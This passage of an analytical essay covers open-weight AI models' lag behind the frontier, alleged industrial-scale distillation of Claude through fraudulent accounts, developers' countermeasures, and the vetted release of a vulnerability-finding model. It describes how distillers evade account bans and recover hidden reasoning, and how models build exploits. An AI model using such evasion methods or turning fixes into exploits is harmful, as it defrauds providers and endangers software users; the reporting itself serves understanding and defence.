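The new version was better and cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On another index from Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53). Willison noted that no earlier open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier. By December, however, Claude Fable 5.2 had advanced the frontier again, scoring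 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

### Could the publishers stop?

All these measurements depend on companies continuing to publish model weights. A company that trains a strong model has no obligation to release its weights, and a handful of Chinese companies have made most of the important recent releases. If they stopped releasing weights, the lag could grow quickly even while they kept training excellent models.

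Scarce compute gives some developers one reason to publish their models' weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that opening K3 let Moonshot turn other companies' computing power into an advantage. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by letting others serve them, and its model reaches more people. Scarcity also influenced Moonshot's research. Fortune (2026) quotes its president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute."

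Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies win users abroad. An American business may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines or use an American host. Businesses also do not always need the most capable model. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and that the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for a model of its own.

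Companies probably also release open models to attract investors. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Its open releases must have helped raise its profile. But shareholders who pay that much will expect revenue to grow enormously, which could later give it a reason to keep its best models closed.

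Some companies have already started to withhold weights or delay their release. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch's data lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Moonshot sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro for eleven and twelve days, respectively, before it published their weights. Moonshot could lengthen that delay, as Meta did with Muse Spark, without giving up on open weights.

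Moonshot has also tightened its licence. K2's licence required large businesses only to display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This lets Moonshot ask for a share of what large hosting companies earn from its model. The condition may be hard to enforce if copyright does not cover weights, but large cloud companies have a lot to lose in a dispute and would probably negotiate.

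A company can also publish a model with some abilities removed. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. Governments may make some of these decisions for the companies. China proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026, and the US government considered banning open-weight models that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

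If the Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, American releases would limit how far open models fell behind. On 3 December 2026, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been about six months instead of three. The Chinese companies also could not withdraw the weights they had already published. Others who could pay for the compute could continue post-training K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot had done with K3.

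Competition from open weights would end only if nearly all the capable publishers stopped releasing them. Each would have a reason to continue, because a company that kept publishing after the others stopped would get most of the attention and many of the users, as DeepSeek did with R1 when most of its strongest competitors were closed.

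## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation of Claude

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret and does not sell access to them in China. According to Anthropic and the US government, Chinese companies collected millions of Claude's answers anyway and trained their own models on them. Nobody has accused these companies of taking the weights. How much they gained therefore depends on how much of Claude's ability another model can learn from Claude's answers.

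### How distillation works

A company starts with prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It usually filters out the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers from the same prompts.

At each step of this training, the student sees the prompt and the answer so far, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

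loss = −log(student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

If the teacher wrote token A and the student had given A a probability of 60 percent, the loss for that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training adjusts the student's weights to make A more likely, and the loss approaches zero as the probability of A approaches 100 percent. The total loss is the sum over all the tokens in all the answers.

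The classic version of distillation also uses the teacher's own probabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns 90 percent to word A and 8 percent to word B. The loss becomes:

loss = −sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

If the teacher gives the last 2 percent to word C, and the student gives the three words 60, 30 and 10 percent, the loss is about 0.60. The loss is lowest, about 0.38, when the student's percentages match the teacher's. From a single example, the student learns that B is a plausible alternative and that C is a poor one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant only this version.

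Claude's customers receive text without these probabilities, which makes copying the model more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If the teacher answers the same prompt a hundred times, it will write A about 90 times and B about 8 times. A student that trains on enough such answers learns roughly the same percentages.

The student model can learn anything that appears in the teacher's answers, such as how to divide a problem into steps or when to use a search tool. It does not receive the teacher's weights, design or training data, and it learns little about subjects the distiller didn't ask about. It may not learn the teacher's refusals either, since a distiller has little reason to collect them.

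In March 2023, a Stanford team created Alpaca by training LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that models trained this way had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

### The disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

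| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | coding by AI agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek was the most famous of the three, but it accounted for only about one exchange in a hundred. Besides copying answers, it used some of its prompts to have Claude grade work against a set of criteria. The grades were meant to serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Other prompts asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

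Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Other American companies made similar complaints, although they share Anthropic's interest. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain the outputs of American models, according to Just Security. Google reported a single campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

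Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Frequent releases help a closed developer stay ahead, but each one also gives distillers better outputs to train on.

### What the answers would cost

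Ho guesses that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, a length suggested by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Anthropic reported 13 million exchanges, so 100 billion tokens would average about 7,700 per exchange.

Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in late 2026, so 100 billion tokens would cost $400,000 if they were all input and $2 million if they were all output. The real cost was probably closer to the lower figure, because in a long session a coding agent resends much of the earlier conversation to the model with every request.

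Distillation can work with far less data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each). That is one twenty-fifth of MiniMax's supposed total, and would cost between $16,000 and $80,000 at the same prices.

These estimates are rough because the exchanges may have been shorter than Lambert assumed, and some distillers paid with stolen cards. But even $2 million is a small expense for a company that trains large models, so price alone will not deter distillation.

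### How much distillation helps

DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 show what a student can learn from a willing teacher. It distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. Epoch AI gives the scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
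| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scored 86 percent as high as its teacher, R1, on MATH, but only 36 percent as high on the harder AIME. Someone who tested it only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had learned.

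Ho says that these students learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on R1's text, which would make the results more relevant to a company that can only buy answers. The paper also reports that a small model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 72.6 percent on AIME after distillation and 47 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning, which cost more.

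Catching up with the frontier is harder. Judging by the MATH benchmark alone, Ho calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by more than a hundredfold, but on GPQA the reduction was only severalfold. He distrusts results that vary so much between tests. To gauge broader ability, he looked at OpenAI's small "mini" models, which OpenAI probably distils from its large ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. From this mixed evidence, he guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

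Representative Pat Harrigan gave a much higher estimate. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, but he gave no evidence that distillation alone could produce it.

Reasoning is the main limit on what a company can gain from distillation. Ho and Lambert both think that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task, so the company still has to build practice tasks and pay for the training itself. Lambert argued in July 2026 that distillation mattered less as Chinese models approached the frontier. He said that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM by training on their outputs, and nobody had.

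If he is right, copied answers are not enough on their own, but they may still be very useful to a company that already has a strong model and plenty of compute. A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and Anthropic says that some laboratories had Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks. The student model then learns from its own attempts, but the teacher has supplied some of the most expensive parts of the process.

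### Larger campaigns

Anthropic's later accusations involved far more data. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

In September Anthropic raised the figure for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July. This period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier figure, so the two totals should not be added. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account.

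The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that some of the companies harmed their own users. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot allegedly fed conversations between users and their own models into Claude, including sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies. Some companies also sent their users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and others bought saved conversations from businesses that resell access.

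On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the distillation campaigns to late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them. The agencies said the six companies had taken "billions of tokens" in total from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. That figure is vague, but it sounds lower than Ho's guess for MiniMax alone.

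### Did Moonshot distil Fable to make Kimi K3?

The most prominent accusation concerned Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at its release. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot introduced it, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and had tried to avoid detection. He gave no figures for how much data Moonshot had taken.

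SiliconANGLE reports that Moonshot did not comment and that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's commerce ministry gave a longer reply, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry says that the accusations lack evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejects the accusation while arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

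The dates seriously weaken the strongest version of the accusation. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, fifteen days before Moonshot introduced K3. He thought this was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

Fifteen days is certainly too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it is long enough for a last round of post-training. At the average rate of the earlier Alibaba campaign, a company could collect 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, in little more than a day. Training on 4 billion tokens would then take a large chip cluster days at most. Any access to Fable before 1 July would have given Moonshot more time. So Moonshot could have used Fable to improve K3, but Fable can hardly explain most of K3's ability.

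Older Claude models may have contributed more to K3 than Fable did. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic reported 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot in February and linked more than 23 million to the company in September. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This makes some distillation of Fable credible, but it does not show how much K3 gained.

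Banned Nvidia chips are another possible explanation for K3's strength. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that the official also accused Moonshot of using them, an accusation Nvidia's chief executive disputed. If Moonshot did have those chips, it needed less help from Claude. Both accusations could still be true, because a company also needs compute to use the data it collects.

Outsiders have few ways to settle such disputes. One method compares the words and phrases that different models use unusually often, and builds a kind of family tree from them. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

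### Threats of sanctions, and two bills

The US government has tried to punish covert distillation without restricting the ordinary kind. In an April White House memo, reported by the security industry association ASIS International, Kratsios accused China of a deliberate distillation campaign. In July he called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the distinction depends on how a company gets the data. The administration treats small or authorised distillation as normal, but calls it theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts or violates another company's terms on an industrial scale.

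Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", along with the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American trade with named foreign companies. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to use that list and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee had advanced in April.

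In October, Harrigan and another House member, George Whitesides, proposed a newer, more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-weight developers rely on. This will be difficult because the training method is the same in both cases.

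The government moved faster on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before overseas data centres can give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule does not mention model outputs, but it limits the computing power these companies can get to train on them.

### Contract terms and ownership of the answers

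Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial terms give customers whatever rights the companies have in the models' outputs, but forbid customers from using the service to train competing models. A customer can therefore own an output and still breach the terms by training a competing model on it. Copyright probably does not cover the outputs, so the companies' protection depends mostly on this contractual ban.

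A company that buys saved Claude conversations from a reseller may never have promised Anthropic that it wouldn't train a competing model on them. The customers whose conversations were sold might have a stronger claim against the buyer than Anthropic does, especially if the conversations contained their business secrets.

Fraud strengthens the owner's case, because American trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. A company that opened accounts under false names would therefore have a weaker defence than an honest customer who studied the same answers, much as Atari's illicit copy of Nintendo's code weakened its defence. But Anthropic would still have to prove that the abilities behind its public answers are a secret, and then collect damages from companies based in China.

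American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for training on their work without permission. Many people therefore found Anthropic's complaint ironic, and the Chinese commerce ministry spoke of a double standard. Using fake accounts is different from reading public websites, but both disputes concern whether someone may train a model on material whose owner objects.

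### Defences and their cost to honest users

Legal remedies are slow and uncertain, so closed developers rely mainly on controlling access. The simplest measure is to check who opens an account. Anthropic tightened verification for its education, security research and start-up programmes because fraudulent accounts often came through them. Students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves to use programmes that were meant to make access easier.

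Checks at sign-up are not enough, because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers, programs that look for signs of distillation in the traffic, such as very many similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. eSecurity Planet warns that heavy business use can look much the same. For example, an insurer might legitimately put thousands of claims through one standard prompt.

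Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly honest customers, because distillers are rare. In a hypothetical service with a million accounts, 1,000 belong to distillers. A classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. It flags 950 distillers and 4,995 honest accounts, so more than five out of six flagged accounts are honest. Banning them all would lose the company good customers, but having employees check each case first would give the distillers longer to collect data.

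Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its reasoning models' steps, so a rival gets the answer without the full chain of steps that makes the best training data. Honest users pay for the hidden tokens but cannot read them to see where an answer went wrong. Distillers still try to recover the steps. Constantin reports that OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of this in September, and the largest campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had the same aim.

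The most aggressive defence is to alter the answers so that they are less useful for training. The US agencies recommend targeted changes when a developer suspects distillation. A customer wrongly suspected of it might rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing it, whereas they would notice a refusal and could complain. Anthropic has said it wants safeguards of this kind that do not affect legitimate customers.

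These measures seem to have had a large effect. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can measure the reduction only for the campaigns it knows about, and the remaining data could still be useful to distillers. A 90 percent cut would reduce 151 million exchanges to about 15 million, nearly as many as the February disclosure attributed to all three companies combined. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

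### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reports from China in November suggest that the defences were slowing some companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work.

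If this is right, distillation was still important to two of the strongest open-weight developers, contrary to what Lambert had argued in July. But the sources were anonymous, and large models are often delayed for other reasons. The new limits on compute will also make it harder to isolate the effect of the safeguards. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

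Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out about three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, showed no sign of a slowdown. It was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. Moonshot had probably collected most of the training data before the defences reached full strength, so its next model will be a better test of them.

According to Constantin, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A closed developer's defences therefore protect its lead only if rivals with comparable models also defend theirs. Meta has less reason to do so because it publishes the weights of some of its models. Anyone with enough compute can download Muse Spark Open and train another model on its full output probabilities, without needing an account that Meta could close.

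## A model reserved for vetted users: Claude Mythos Preview

To defend against distillation, Anthropic looks for a few dishonest customers among many honest ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it chose the customers before giving them access. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

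Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to everyone.

### Time for defenders

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's limited release would let defenders start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". They expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had. But they thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly.

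Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total. They revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network, along with several dozen other findings.

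Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic worried less about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into complete attacks, or exploits. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect to create it too by training models to program better.

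Outside evidence supports the claim about exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, was about three months ahead of the trend.

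*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on the day of the announcement. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. Nobody has reported that they took the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

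Restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little if attackers could do the same work with models they already had. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this within days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes giving eight models the code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. The flaw was a buffer overflow, a common mistake in which a program copies data into a space too small to hold it.

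Fort gave the models the one function that contained the flaw, rather than asking them to search FreeBSD for it. He told them that the function handled data from the network and asked them to assess its security. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depended on how computers handle very large numbers. Past a certain size the arithmetic wraps around, so the program could treat one number as both below one limit and above another. Fort prompted the models to consider this wraparound, but only one of the eight, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw. Moonshot's Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

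These results show that small open-weight models can recognise some serious flaws when shown the right few lines of code. Fort acknowledged that this was an upper limit on what the models would achieve when searching alone. He argued that a well-designed system can find those lines for them, and that many cheap models searching everywhere may find more flaws than one expensive model that has to guess where to look.

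In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested whether models could find each flaw when given the whole file containing it. It ran five models eight times on each file: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Semgrep counted Qwen 3.6 Plus as open, although Alibaba sold it only through an API. The models named the right function as their main finding in two of 40 runs on the FreeBSD file and one of 40 on the OpenBSD file. No run described either flaw completely.

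When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three American models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs and Qwen did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. In at most three of 40 runs, the model both explained it fully and concluded that the code was unsafe.

Semgrep's experiments suggest that finding the right place to look is much harder than recognising a flaw there. They are weaker evidence about open models in particular, because the best closed models on general sale failed too. They also did not reproduce Anthropic's conditions, since eight attempts per model could easily miss something that Mythos Preview found in one of a thousand runs. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models and a system that narrowed the search for them, but it did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

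A model that finds the flaw in vulnerable code hasn't shown much skill if it also reports one in the corrected code. A reader named Chase Brower gave the smallest of AISLE's models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the old and corrected versions through several models, three times each for most of them. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time. On the corrected code, GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, but Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and the smallest model were wrong all three times.

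Fort called the test fair and said it supported his main argument that the system around a model is the valuable part, because that system has to filter out such mistakes. Mythos Preview can do some of this filtering itself by building a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real. AISLE had asked its models only to describe an attack on FreeBSD, not to build one, so its results do not affect Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model.

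It is less certain how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, found only one minor vulnerability. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier AI tools.

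### How long the lead lasts

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it.

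The other was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model had to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave this result less weight because it had only a few such simulations. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months.

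Open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but they help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

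The lag of four to seven months is little guide to when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April. AISI warned that the figure did not predict when open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. On the same simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

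In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This arrangement resembled Glasswing but was much shorter. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. A few urgent flaws can be fixed in two weeks, but most users need longer to install the fixes.

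GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test on known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already concluded that the best models were close to the maximum score on this test, so it no longer distinguished well between them. GLM-5.3 trailed both American models on ExploitBench, which measures exploit development.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a broader estimate from 16 October. It ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity and puts it six to seven months behind closed models. That lag is longer than the four months AISI found on its short tasks, but the two organisations used different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between July and October. It is also longer than the general lag of about three months in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not help close the gap, since Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing it.

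Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's launch was January or February, when Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. No open-weight model appears to have matched Mythos Preview by early December, eight months after the announcement. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The six-month point has only just passed.

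### What the months bought

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of these and about 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the progress to more capable models and to better methods of directing them and filtering their output.

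Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It does publish figures for the open-source software it scanned itself. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the number of flaws reported and patched in May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) has newer figures. The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
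|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 532 of these flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 that remained. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others may decide that a reported flaw does not need fixing. But each new report would add to it.

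People's time is the scarce resource, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, write a report, design a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Business customers using the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Engineers who knew the code seem to have mattered more to them than access to the most capable model.

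Critics have also questioned the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Publishing the details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding instead. The hash is a short code computed from the full description, and anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic has not changed the text.

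In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked this public record on behalf of VulnCheck, another security company, after almost five months. The dashboard counted 421 fixes, but he could find only 202 in the record. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. However, by November, outside security firms had confirmed as real 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

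A finished fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, found that Firefox fixes appeared in the public source code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of the Windows computers a company manages through it, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Fixes for medical devices and industrial equipment often take far longer.

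During this delay the fix puts users at risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Working from 18 published Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model could therefore already turn fixes into exploits before users received the fixes, although it had not caught up with Mythos Preview overall.

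Glasswing's head start was most useful where a partner could find a flaw, fix it and update its users within the same few months. Mozilla could do this, and has since moved its smaller Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. A volunteer project whose code runs inside hospital equipment may still be exposed long after attackers have an equally capable model.

### Defenders without access

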